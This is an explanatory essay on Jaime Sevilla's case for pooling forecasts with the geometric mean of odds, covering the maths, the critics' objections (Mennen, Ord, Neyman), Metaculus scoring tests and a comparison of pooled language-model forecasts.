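# Jaime Sevilla's case for pooling forecasts with the geometric mean of odds

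## What does Sevilla recommend, and how is the pooled forecast computed?

Forecast pooling, or forecast aggregation, combines several probabilities for the same event, from different experts or models, into one. If four sources give four different probabilities of a nuclear war in a given year, a person deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs a single figure. Ideally the forecasters would compare their reasoning until they agreed, but people often don't have time for that, so they use a formula. The ordinary average is a common choice, but statisticians have proposed others. The choice of formula can change the result slightly or by a factor of ten, depending on how far apart the forecasts are and how close they are to 0% or 100%.

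Jaime Sevilla has argued since 2021 that the geometric mean of the odds should be the default formula for pooling forecasts. Sevilla is co-founder and chief executive of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies the trajectory of AI. He worked out the argument while he was a doctoral student at the University of Aberdeen, from 2020 to 2022 according to his CV. He presented it in four posts on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), and much of the criticism is in the comments on those posts.

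The earliest, *Aggregating forecasts*, probably dates from the summer of 2020, since an EA Forum question of 7 August 2020 links to it. Sevilla ended it undecided. The main statement of the case, *When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds*, followed on 3 September 2021. By 6 October Sevilla had published *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, which kept the geometric mean of odds as the default but listed exceptions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, published on 29 December 2021, tentatively advised pushing the pooled forecast further from 50%.

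### Odds, pools and scores

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A 10% chance has odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1:9, a 50% chance has odds of 1:1, and a 99% chance has odds of 99:1. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, so they are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Unlike probabilities, log odds have no upper or lower limit, and they spread out the values near 0% and 100%. For example, 0.1% and 0.01% differ by only 0.09 percentage points, but they are about as far apart in log odds as 10% and 50%.

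Sevilla compares three simple pools for yes-or-no events:

- The mean of probabilities adds up the forecasts and divides by their number. Statisticians also call this linear pooling.
- The median takes the middle forecast, or the midpoint of the middle two.
- The geometric mean of odds converts each forecast to odds, multiplies the n odds together, takes the n-th root, and converts the result back to a probability.

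In symbols, with o₁ to oₙ for the forecasters' odds:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Averaging the log odds and then exponentiating gives the geometric mean of the odds, which is why the method is also called logarithmic pooling. One commenter on the September post worked through the forecasts 10%, 30%, 40% and 90%. Their odds are 0.111, 0.429, 0.667 and 9, the product is 0.286, and the fourth root of that is 0.731, which converts back to about 42%. The median of the four forecasts is 35% and their mean is 42.5%, so pooling the odds instead of averaging the probabilities makes almost no difference here.

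The Brier score and the log score both measure how well a pooled forecast did on events that have since resolved. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better on both, but the log score can differ widely between confident mistakes that have nearly the same Brier score. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and just under 1.00, while their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

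### Two candidates that were the same method

When he wrote *Aggregating forecasts*, Sevilla was choosing between the geometric mean of the odds and the geometric mean of the probabilities, and he had no reason to prefer either. The evidence he had found seemed divided. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues had reported good results for a method based on the odds. In a 2012 survey, Denis Allard and colleagues had recommended geometric means of probabilities on theoretical grounds, chiefly because they satisfy external Bayesianity, which means that pooling forecasts and then updating on shared evidence gives the same answer as updating first and then pooling.

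Eric Neyman, who has co-written research on combining forecasts, cleared this up in a comment. Suppose Alice gives an 80% chance of rain and Bob gives 99%. Their odds are 4:1 and 99:1. The geometric mean is about 19.9:1, which converts to a 95.2% chance of rain. Applying the same procedure to their chances of no rain, 20% and 1%, gives 4.8%, so the two pooled chances add up to 100%.

Taking the geometric mean of the raw probabilities instead gives 89.0% for rain and 4.5% for no rain. The two add up to 93.5%, so the answer depends on whether someone asks about rain or about dry weather. The repair is to divide each figure by their sum, and 89.0/93.5 is 95.2% again. In general, if G is the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities that the event happens and H is the geometric mean of their probabilities that it does not, then

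pooled probability = G / (G + H)

This is the geometric mean of odds in another form, because G divided by H equals the n-th root of the product of the individual odds. Sevilla added a note to his post accepting the point. The theoretical argument and the experimental result now supported the same method, and about a year later he recommended it outright.

### How much the choice changes the answer

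For a real case Sevilla took an article by Luisa Rodriguez on the yearly chance of nuclear war, which averaged four estimates: 1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%. Their mean is 1.10%, or odds of about 1:90. As odds the four are roughly 1:70, 1:44, 1:255 and 1:249. Multiplying 70, 44, 255 and 249 gives about 196 million, whose fourth root is about 118, so the pooled odds are 1:118 and the pooled probability is 0.84%. (The median falls between the two, at 0.90%.)

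The gap is about a quarter of a percentage point, which Sevilla granted is small, but the odds differ by a factor of 1.3. He thought this would probably not matter in a cost-benefit calculation, where expected value is proportional to the probability, but could matter to someone who used the figure as a starting point and updated it on further evidence. The distinction is weaker than he made it sound. If a war would do a fixed amount of harm, the expected harm also falls by about a quarter when 1.10% becomes 0.84%, and a funder comparing nuclear risk with other causes would notice.

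He also simulated the gap between the two pools by drawing 100,000 sets of ten forecasts with normally distributed log odds. When the forecasts mostly lay between 10% and 90%, the pools typically differed by 0 to 3 percentage points. When they ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%, the difference reached as much as 18 points. So if all of a panel's forecasts are between 20% and 70%, the choice of pool makes little practical difference. For rare events, percentage points are a poor measure of the gap because a small absolute difference can be a large relative one, as the nuclear example shows.

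### Do extreme forecasts deserve the extra weight?

Sevilla's most intuitive argument involves two forecasters. An outsider who knows little about the matter gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider with privileged information gives it 0.1%. The mean of the probabilities is 5.05%. If the insider instead says 0.01%, a claim ten times as strong, the mean only falls to 5.005%, so the insider's extra information barely affects it. Pooling with the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second. The median has the same problem as the mean, because the two are equal when there are only two forecasts.

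Alex Mennen, who defended the opposite thesis in the LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* (online by 12 November 2021), thought this example was close to cheating. Readers know from the story that the extreme forecaster is better informed. Anyone who knew that would give the insider more weight, whatever the formula, but neither pooling method uses that information. The example therefore favours whichever method happens to produce extreme answers.

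Mennen's post also has a case where the less extreme forecaster has the remarkable information. Two experts give probabilities for every possible sequence of a coin's next 20 flips. The first gives each of the 1,048,576 sequences the same chance, a little under one in a million. The second gives 10% to one sequence, 00100010101111010000, and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Anyone who knew nothing special about the coin would give that sequence about one in a million, but 10% is an astonishing claim that nobody should make without strong evidence. The amount of evidence behind a probability depends on where the forecaster started, so a probability near zero may reflect no evidence at all.

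The mean of probabilities for that sequence is 5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 3,000. It is debatable whether this counts against the geometric mean. It multiplies the first expert's odds by 341 and divides the second's by 341, so it gives the two equal weight. That is wrong if the second expert really does know something about the coin, and the example shows that the more extreme forecast isn't always the better informed one. The same can happen on ordinary questions when the event is rare to begin with. We can't tell from the four nuclear estimates alone whether 0.39% or 2.21% rests on better evidence.

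Mennen's second objection concerned unreliable forecasters. One person in a panel of ten can shift the mean of probabilities by at most ten percentage points, but can move the average of the log odds as far as they like by giving a small enough probability. A commenter replied with a lottery example: nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean of probabilities is about 1 in 100, which is far too high, while the geometric mean of odds gives roughly 1 in 20 million. Another reader kept much the same numbers but changed the question to whether you will catch, within a year, a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. This time the outlier is right, and no formula that uses only the ten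 numbers can distinguish the two cases.

Sevilla answered Mennen that he had made the insider better informed only for illustration. He believed the argument worked just as well with two equally knowledgeable forecasters, because discarding the information in the extreme forecast seemed bad. This restates his intuition more than it defends it. Mennen nonetheless conceded that the example is fair if people who give extreme probabilities tend to know more in practice, and supposed that this was probably true of the data that had favoured log odds.

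A simulation in the comments on Mennen's post shows one way it could be true. Several experts each observe the same unfolding process at a random moment and report the current probability. Those who observe it later know more, and their forecasts are on average further from 50%. Averaging log odds gives these forecasts more influence than averaging probabilities does, and it performs better across a wide range of settings. The commenter who built the model warned that a toy example can make any method look good.

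In September, Sevilla dismissed noisy forecasts as one of a few "uncommon and somewhat contrived" reasons to avoid his method. By October, he had given them their own branch in the flowchart of *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*. There he recommended excluding badly calibrated outliers and taking the geometric mean of odds of the rest or, if that is impossible, using something resistant to outliers, such as the median. In the same flowchart, he recommended the mean of probabilities for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and suggested extremizing, that is, moving the pooled forecast further from 50%, for communities with a record of underconfidence. He advised people to publish the spread and number of forecasts along with the pooled figure, and warned them against trying several methods and keeping the answer they liked best.

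### How sure Sevilla was

Sevilla labelled his first LessWrong post "confused". He recommends the geometric mean of odds with little hedging in the conclusion of the September post, but he was more careful in its opening note. His impression was that most researchers who had looked into the topic preferred the method, and he admitted that he was citing only one study with direct empirical evidence for it, the 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues, with 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions on geopolitics. In the other experiment he had found, which David Seaver ran in 1978 with groups of four people answering trivia questions, the two pooling methods performed about equally. Sevilla's explanation was that the forecasts all lay between 5% and 95%, where the methods barely differ. This is reasonable, but if he is right, Seaver's result is not evidence for either method. He considered external Bayesianity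 a weaker argument than the 2014 data, because the mean of probabilities also has attractive theoretical properties.

Some readers were more confident in Sevilla's advice than he was. When one commenter worried that people would learn about odds and geometric means only for the advice to change within a year, the forecaster Nuño Sempere offered to bet $80 against $20 that it would not. Owen Cotton-Barratt put the chance of simply returning to the mean of probabilities at probably under 1%, though he thought it much more likely that some other method would prove better in particular circumstances.

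## Are there principled reasons to average log odds, and when should probabilities be averaged instead?

The main theoretical argument for averaging log odds is external Bayesianity, the property that pooling before or after updating gives the same result. Suppose one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. Both then see evidence that they agree is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, so by Bayes' rule each triples their odds. The first expert moves from 1:9 to 1:3, or 25%, and the second from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. The geometric mean of the new odds is 1:1, or 50%. Pooling the original forecasts first gives odds of 1:3, and tripling those also gives 1:1.

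With the mean of probabilities, the result depends on whether updating or pooling comes first. If the experts update first, the mean of 25% and 75% is 50%. If someone pools first, the mean is 30%, or odds of 3:7, and updating on the evidence then gives odds of 9:7, or 56.25%.

With the geometric mean of odds, updating each forecast on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating, because the evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log odds and therefore to the average. Sevilla liked this because the group then behaves like one person with a single set of prior beliefs who updates them by Bayes' rule.

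The statistician Christian Genest proved in 1984 that very few pools have this property. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) summarizes the result as showing that any pool that is externally Bayesian and respects unanimity must be logarithmic. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) adds that the experts' weights must sum to one, because otherwise the pool would count shared evidence too many or too few times. If the weights are also equal, the pool for a yes-or-no event is the geometric mean of odds.

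Sevilla took this to mean that his method was the only externally Bayesian one that treats all experts alike. But for a single yes-or-no event, the median of an odd number of forecasts also qualifies. If five people all triple their odds, the person in the middle stays in the middle, so the median is the same whether they update before or after pooling. The uniqueness result holds only for questions with more than two possible answers.

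### Should the evidence also change whom to trust?

Alex Mennen thought external Bayesianity was a property to avoid in a pool that always treats experts symmetrically. Evidence about the event is also evidence about the experts, because some experts expected that evidence more than others did. Suppose the evidence in the example had a 60% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The expert at 10% should have given the evidence a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 24%, and the expert at 50% should have given it 40%. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now give them weights of 24/64 and 40/64, or 0.375 and 0.625.

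With these weights, the mean of the updated forecasts is 0.375 × 25% + 0.625 × 75% = 56.25%, the same result as pooling first. So the mean of probabilities handles evidence consistently if the weights change along with the forecasts. The geometric mean becomes inconsistent when the weights change, because applying the new weights to the log odds gives 56.8%, while pooling first gives 50%.

Sevilla replied that he wasn't sure he followed, since pooling gives nobody new information about the experts. Mennen answered that the information comes from the evidence, not the pooling. I think this answer works, but the reweighting has a precise meaning only for someone who believes that one of the experts has the right model but doesn't know which. If the experts each have part of the truth, the argument doesn't determine how much their weights should change.

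Eric Neyman offered a justification that doesn't involve updating. Someone who knows nothing about pooling could pick one of the two experts at random and repeat that expert's forecast. If the forecasts are 10% and 50%, the average penalty under the Brier score is 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Reporting the mean, 30%, lowers the penalty by 0.04 in either case, to 0.49 or 0.09, and no other forecast guarantees a larger reduction. Under the log score, the forecast with the largest guaranteed reduction is 25%, which comes from the geometric mean of odds and lowers the penalty by about 0.11 in both cases. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes the general correspondence, in which each proper scoring rule has its own pooling method. Neyman advised that people who care about the difference between 1% and 0.01% have a reason to prefer both the log score and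 the geometric mean of odds, while people who would round both probabilities to zero might as well average probabilities.

Sevilla also found it natural to average log odds because Bayes' rule adds them. Mennen agreed that multiplying odds is natural, but saw no reason to take the n-th root of the product.

### Probabilities that do not add up to one

Mennen's other main objection, in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, is that pooling by the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In the example, exactly one of three outcomes, A, B and C, must happen. The first expert gives A 50% and the other two 25% each. The second expert favours B in the same way, and the third favours C. Each outcome therefore gets odds of 1:1 from one expert and 1:3 from the other two. The geometric mean of these odds is about 1:2.1, or 32.5%, so the three pooled probabilities add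 up to a little over 97%. The mean of probabilities correctly gives each outcome a third. The median does much worse than either, giving each outcome 25%, for a total of 75%.

A commenter proposed dividing each pooled probability by their sum, which makes each one third again. Mennen answered that the probability of A would then depend on which other questions people had asked, being 32.5% if they asked only about A and 33.3% if they also asked about B and C. Whatever the experts believe, asking the extra questions can raise the probability of A but never lower it. Anyone who knows in advance that a question will raise their probability of A should have raised it already.

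Splitting an outcome into parts on which the experts disagree lowers its total geometric mean. The experts' probabilities for "not A" are 50%, 75% and 75%, which have a geometric mean of 65.5%. If "not A" is split into B and C, each has a geometric mean of 31.5%, for a total of 63%. A therefore gets a larger share when the means are rescaled to sum to 100%.

Sevilla first conceded that the example counted against averaging log odds, but he later withdrew this, saying that merging outcomes is, surprisingly, not a natural operation in Bayesian reasoning. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* reports Genest's proof that a pool respecting unanimity can't satisfy both external Bayesianity and the additivity requirement unless it simply copies one expert, so we have to choose between those two properties.

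Some statisticians have questioned both tests. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites Dennis Lindley, as well as Genest and James Zidek, for the view that a pooled distribution is nobody's actual belief and so need not behave like one. On that view, probabilities pooled with the geometric mean would not have to add up to 100%, but the case for external Bayesianity would also be weaker, since it appealed to Sevilla because it made the group behave like one person. In practice, the additivity problem matters to someone who pools several risks separately and then adds them up, but not to someone who needs one probability for one event.

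### When exactly one source is right

Owen Cotton-Barratt favoured the geometric mean in general, but pointed out a case where the mean of probabilities is exactly right: one of the estimates is correct and nobody knows which. If each of n estimates has the same chance of being the correct one, the probability of the event is

(1/n) × p₁ + (1/n) × p₂ + … + (1/n) × pₙ

which is the ordinary mean. This is a mixture, and the philosopher Toby Ord said that he often thinks about disagreeing experts in this way. He suspected that Sevilla's recommendation was wrong for many decisions, and gave examples.

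In the first, you can have a sure 10 or a gamble that pays 500 with probability p and otherwise nothing. One expert puts p at 10% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5.05%, so the gamble is worth 25.25 and you should take it. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, so the gamble is worth about 5 and you should refuse. If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but under the geometric mean the gamble is worth less than 10 even with a prize a thousand times larger. If the second expert says exactly zero, no prize is large enough. Ord thought it was crazy to refuse every prize when the other expert gives a one in ten chance of winning.

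*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an EA Forum analysis, had the same problem. It combined forecasters' answers into many synthetic forecasts and took their geometric mean, which gave a risk of about 1.6% that an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe. Critics preferred the mean, 9.7%. One commenter read the synthetic forecasts as possible worlds, some with a risk below 1% and others above 35%. On that reading, we live in exactly one of these worlds, and the mean is the right summary. Another commenter thought the choice of pooling method was a minor fault compared with treating the forecasters' answers at each stage as independent.

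Ord's second example, by contrast, supports a lower pooled risk than either mean gives. Two experts give an institution a 10% and a 0.1% chance of failing each year, and the value of a decision is proportional to how long the institution lasts. Averaging the probabilities gives a risk of 5.05% and an expected lifespan of 19.8 years, while the geometric mean implies about 100 years. Ord preferred to average the experts' implied lifespans, 10 years and 1,000 years, to get 505 years. A constant yearly risk of 0.198% would give the same lifespan.

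The 5.05% and the 505 years are compatible if one expert is right, because 5.05% is only the risk in the first year. Every year without a failure is evidence for the more optimistic expert. After ten such years, the optimist is nearly three times as likely to be right as the pessimist, and the risk for the next year has fallen to about 2.7%. It is therefore a mistake to assume that the pooled risk for the first year stays the same in later years.

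Sevilla replied that Ord's examples implicitly assume only one expert is correct. He accepted averaging probabilities in that situation, but not when experts have already weighed each other's arguments and report an overall view. He called this argument poor and admitted that his evidence couldn't show when the geometric mean is better. He was firmer that the best estimate of a probability shouldn't depend on what someone plans to do with it. The spread of the forecasts matters because it indicates how far new information might move the estimate. This seems right, and it means that high stakes alone are no reason to change the pooling method, and that Ord's gamble supports averaging probabilities only as far as the assumption that only one expert is correct holds.

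Nuño Sempere objected to another of Ord's examples, in which two surveyors put the chance that a holiday rental will collapse tonight at 50% and 0.00000000001%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 3 million. Sempere said that reasonably calibrated forecasters would almost never disagree like this unless one of them had decisive information, such as having already seen how a coin landed, or something had gone badly wrong. Ord answered that scientists do report such numbers, because they pass on a calculation's output without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. Sempere suggested interviewing the scientists and pooling the probabilities of forecasters who had read the interviews.

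Ord's card example is a problem for every simple pooling method. Someone deals a Jack, a Queen and a King to A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately report a 50% chance that C will win. Neither would report 50% if they had the King, so C must have it, and the right answer is 100%. In another situation, two forecasts of 50% could mean that nobody knows anything, so no formula that uses only the numbers can always be right. Sevilla agreed, but thought the dependence between the two experts was unusual, and later pointed to a condition on how their information overlaps that the example violates.

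### The assumptions behind each pool

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) identifies situations in which particular pooling formulas give exactly the right probability, and measures how much using the wrong one worsens the forecast. Averaging probabilities is right when two forecasts describe alternative cases. If a question about "Cambridge" is equally likely to mean the English or the American city, and the probability of yes is 30% for one and 80% for the other, the overall probability is 55%.

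If two forecasters start from a shared prior of 50% and then see independent evidence, the right method is to multiply their odds without taking a root. Two forecasts of 80% have odds of 4:1 each, so the combined odds are 16:1, or 94%. The result also depends on the prior. In Mennen's example, two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. The combined answer is 10% if they started from 50%, but 50% if they started from 10%.

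The geometric mean of odds gives the exact answer when two forecasters are repeating the same evidence. It is also exact when they have independent evidence, share a 50% prior, and both report log odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) attributes a similar distinction to Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who argued for geometric pooling when information is shared and multiplication when it is private.

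Tammet and colleagues then simulated each situation and measured how much worse the log score was than that of the correct probability, in bits per forecast:

| Situation | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplied odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of two cases applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, 50% prior | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, log odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

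This gives some support to Sevilla's default, since the geometric mean loses almost nothing where averaging probabilities is correct and does better in the other two situations. But the 0.002-bit loss is an average over many simulated pairs. For Ord's forecasts of 10% and 0.1%, using the geometric mean in a true mixture loses about 0.06 bits, roughly thirty times as much.

Real forecasters usually share some evidence and have some of their own. In a simulation of that case, Tammet and colleagues found that no fixed multiplier on the log odds gave the right answer, because the correct adjustment varied by question. They also proved that, for two forecasts, all three pools in the table fall on the same side of 50%. The choice of pool therefore can't change a decision that depends only on whether an event is more likely than not, but it can change one that depends on whether a risk exceeds 1%.

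### Sevilla's exceptions, and the median

By October 2021 Sevilla had accepted these objections as exceptions to using the geometric mean of odds. He would average probabilities when forecasts rest on different assumptions, weighting each forecast by the probability of its assumption. His example was forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, first assuming it will come from methods like today's transformers and then assuming it will come from emulated brains. He still used the geometric mean of odds to pool experts' overall views. For communities that predict "yes" too often, he also suggested the geometric mean of the raw probabilities, but he dropped this suggestion when a later test no longer supported it.

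The line between models and overall views isn't sharp. A commenter pointed out that models can be more or less mutually exclusive, and that human judgements are models too. Sevilla speculated that the important thing was how much the forecasters relied on different information.

Sevilla falls back on the median when bad outliers can't be excluded. The median limits their influence by ignoring how far they are from the other forecasts. If three people say 1%, 1% and 60%, the median is 1%, the geometric mean of odds is about 5% and the mean is about 21%. The median would still be 1% if the third person had said 2% or 99.9%. This is useful if that person misread the question, but it discards crucial information if only they know the answer. When someone asked Sevilla about extinction risks calculated by fitting different curves to the same data, he preferred the mean, because the high estimates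 showed that ruling out the worst case was the priority, but he advised reporting the median as well.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking medians improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. This is good evidence for pooling, but the comparison is with individuals, so it doesn't show that the median beats other pooling methods.

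Prominent forecasts about AI have used several of these methods. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, dropped the highest and lowest of its 11 forecasts and took the geometric mean of odds of the rest, which gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The individual forecasts ran from 3% to 91.5%. For a set of possible catastrophes in October 2024, Samotsvety used the best model's probability where there was one and the geometric mean of odds for more subjective risks. The Persuasion Tournament reported medians, and Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give its figures for human extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among domain experts. Epoch AI, Sevilla's own institute, followed his rule in a review of AI timelines. It averaged the probabilities of explicit models, for a median arrival date of 2089, and used the geometric mean of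 odds for people's overall judgements, for a median of 2045. Those dates come from different inputs, so they don't isolate the effect of the pooling method. A commenter called Linch gives an example that does, in which three equally trusted sources put the risk that an organisation will shut down for a particular reason at 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The mean is 3.4% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.1%, low enough that many people wouldn't investigate further, even though one of the three sources puts the risk at 10%.

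## Which method scored better on questions that have resolved?

In September 2021, Sevilla knew of two experiments with real forecasters. The one that favoured his method was a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues, in which the geometric mean of odds had a clearly better Brier score than the mean or the median of the probabilities. Some more complicated methods, including extremized ones, did better still. The study had 1,300 forecasters, which makes each pooled forecast very stable, but only 69 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could change the ranking.

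The two means roughly tied in David Seaver's 1978 trivia experiment, which had more questions (100) but only eleven groups of four people. Sevilla also pointed to simulations that favoured his method, including some by Allard and colleagues. But simulations by Tammet and colleagues show that which method wins depends on the assumptions made about the forecasters' information.

### The Metaculus test

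Within about a month, a commenter called Simon M had provided a larger test using Metaculus, a website where mostly unpaid volunteers forecast public questions. Simon M downloaded 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, with a median of 78 forecasters per question, and pooled the forecasts on each one in several ways.

Simon M calculated each pool twice, first counting all forecasters equally and then using Metaculus's own weights, which favour people who have updated recently. (The community forecast that Metaculus displayed at the time was a median with these weights.) Lower scores are better:

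| Pool | Brier, weighted | Log, weighted | Brier, unweighted | Log, unweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of probabilities, not rescaled | 0.114 | 0.368 | 0.128 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the median, and the median beat the mean, on both scores and with both kinds of weighting. The differences are small. A forecaster who always gave the correct answer a probability of 69.1% would get a log score of 0.370, and one who always gave it 67.6% would get 0.392.

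Recency weighting made a bigger difference than the choice of pool. It improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds by 0.014, while switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds improved it by only 0.006 to 0.008. Even the worst weighted pool did better than the best unweighted one. This is unsurprising, since an old forecast may have missed months of news that no pooling formula can supply. Someone combining a handful of published estimates should probably check their dates before choosing a mean.

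Simon M also concluded that weighting forecasters by the quality of their past forecasts helps more than weighting by recency. The evidence was the Metaculus Prediction, the site's proprietary forecast, which scored 0.110 and 0.359. But that algorithm also extremizes, so its lead doesn't isolate the effect of weighting by quality, and its scores cover only 722 of the questions. Simon M later added that the algorithm had been underperforming on more recent questions.

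A Metaculus employee later tested a cruder way of using track records on 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters each. Medians of only the best 5 to 30 forecasters never clearly beat the median of everyone. Past performance may be useful for weighting forecasters, but using only the best ones doesn't seem to work.

Another proposal was to fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the forecasts and use its mean or median. On 856 Metaculus questions with recency weighting, the fitted curve's median scored 0.118 and 0.378, worse than the geometric mean of odds but slightly better than the ordinary median. The curve's mean did slightly worse than the ordinary mean. Sevilla had already lost some enthusiasm for the idea after making one of five forecasts a hundred times smaller and finding that the curve's mean hardly changed.

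### Why the unscaled geometric mean came first

The unscaled geometric mean of probabilities, which Neyman had shown to be inconsistent, scored best in the table. This result is awkward for Sevilla, who asked Simon M to explain it.

This happened because Metaculus users expected "yes" too often. Many questions ask whether some interesting event that people are talking about will happen, and such events usually don't. The unscaled geometric mean happens to correct for this bias because it is never higher than the geometric mean of odds. For forecasts of 1% and 30%, it gives 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 6.2%.

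Sevilla checked this by recoding about 860 questions so that "yes" became "no". For each question, he took the geometric mean of the forecast chances of "no" and subtracted it from 100%. For forecasts of 1% and 30%, the chances of "no" are 99% and 70%. Their geometric mean is 83.2%, so the recoded forecast is 16.8%. That is about three times the 5.5% that the geometric mean gives without recoding, and higher than the ordinary mean of 15.5%. Recoding doesn't affect the other pools, but it made the unscaled geometric mean score significantly worse.

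Sevilla therefore regarded the method as a hack for lowering the geometric mean of odds, and thought that better corrections probably existed.

The episode is a reason for caution about the rest of the table. The unscaled method led by 0.002 on both weighted scores, but Sevilla stopped recommending it because that lead disappeared when he later reran the test. The geometric mean of odds and the median differ by only 0.005 in Brier score. The overrating of "yes" may also have contributed to Sevilla's own result. When all the forecasts are below 50%, the geometric mean of odds is never higher than the ordinary mean, so it too would score better if the community overrated unlikely events.

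### Does each score favour its own pool?

In the Metaculus data, the geometric mean of odds did better than the mean of probabilities on both the Brier score and the log score. Eric Neyman's argument about trusting a random expert might suggest that the mean of probabilities should do better on the Brier score and the geometric mean of odds on the log score. Neyman said he would probably have predicted the Metaculus result, and that his argument was not advice to choose the pooling method based on the scoring rule.

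The two results are compatible because a guarantee has to hold whichever way the event turns out, while an average over hundreds of questions depends on how often each outcome occurs. In Neyman's example, with forecasts of 10% and 50%, the geometric pool of 25% doesn't guarantee an improvement under the Brier score. If the event happens, the pool's penalty is 0.5625, worse than the 0.53 expected from picking one of the two experts at random. If the event doesn't happen, the pool's penalty is 0.0625, better than the 0.13 expected from picking at random.

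Suppose a forecaster faces many questions on which the experts disagree in this way. Under the Brier score, 25% is the better forecast if fewer than about 27.5% of the events happen, and the mean of 30% is better if more do. The dividing line under the log score is also about 27.5%. Over many such questions, the same forecast will therefore nearly always do better on both scores, so the geometric mean's lead on both is not two separate pieces of evidence.

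### What the Metaculus test can't settle

The biggest limitation is that Simon M's script places all forecasts on a grid from 1% to 99%, so it can't test more extreme ones. The grid matches Metaculus's rules at the time. According to the EA Forum post *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, the site accepted nothing above 99% and used steps of one percentage point. Forecasters could not have entered two of the four nuclear war estimates that Sevilla pooled, 0.39% and 0.40%, or the insider's 0.1% in his main example.

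It isn't obvious which method benefits from the site's limits on forecasts. The limits exclude cases where someone with excellent information rightly gives an event one chance in 10,000, which is where Sevilla expects the geometric mean of odds to do best. But they also protect the geometric mean of odds from its worst failures by reducing how far one careless forecaster can move it. Suppose nine people give an event 20% and a tenth gives it 1%, the lowest forecast the site allows. The geometric mean of odds gives 15.4% and the ordinary mean gives 18.1%. If the tenth person could enter one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds would drop to 3.5%, while the ordinary mean would still be 18%.

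Removing the limits would not settle the matter for rare events. The two pools gave 1.10% and 0.84% for nuclear war, and distinguishing rates that close by two standard errors would take nearly 6,000 independent events of about that probability. Resolved questions are therefore unlikely to show directly which pool is better for a yearly risk of nuclear war, so the choice there depends more on the theoretical arguments.

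Simon M also gave no error bars. The last three pools are in the same order in every column of the table, but all four columns use the same 847 outcomes, so they aren't independent evidence. The average includes many questions on which the forecasters agreed and every pool gave nearly the same answer. One commenter suggested repeating the test only on questions with a wide spread of forecasts, where the choice of pool matters more.

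Finally, all the questions come from one community, Metaculus. Alex Mennen suspected that the geometric mean of odds scored better only because the forecasters in such tests were underconfident. Toby Ord called Metaculus forecasters a special case among the experts whose probabilities people might want to combine. A typical Metaculus question also has dozens of forecasters, many of whom have seen one another's predictions. The result is therefore weaker evidence for someone combining three scientific models or four published estimates.

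### Pools of language models

More recent comparisons using language models are less favourable to Sevilla's default. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions before anyone knows the answers and scores the forecasts as the questions resolve. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions, set aside the best model in each group, and pooled the others in pairs. They then scored the pooled forecasts from all 1,121 pairs with the Brier score.

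The mean of probabilities did at least as well as both members of the pair in 65.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for the geometric mean of odds. It also matched or beat the best model in the group slightly more often, in 6.2% of cases against 4.6%. The geometric mean of odds more often came within 5% of the best model's score, in 33.5% of cases against 30.8%. When Peng and colleagues required each group to share at least 4,000 questions instead of 1,000, only 97 pairs remained. The mean of probabilities had a larger advantage in those pairs, doing at least as well as both members in 73.2% of them, against 51.5% for the geometric mean of odds.

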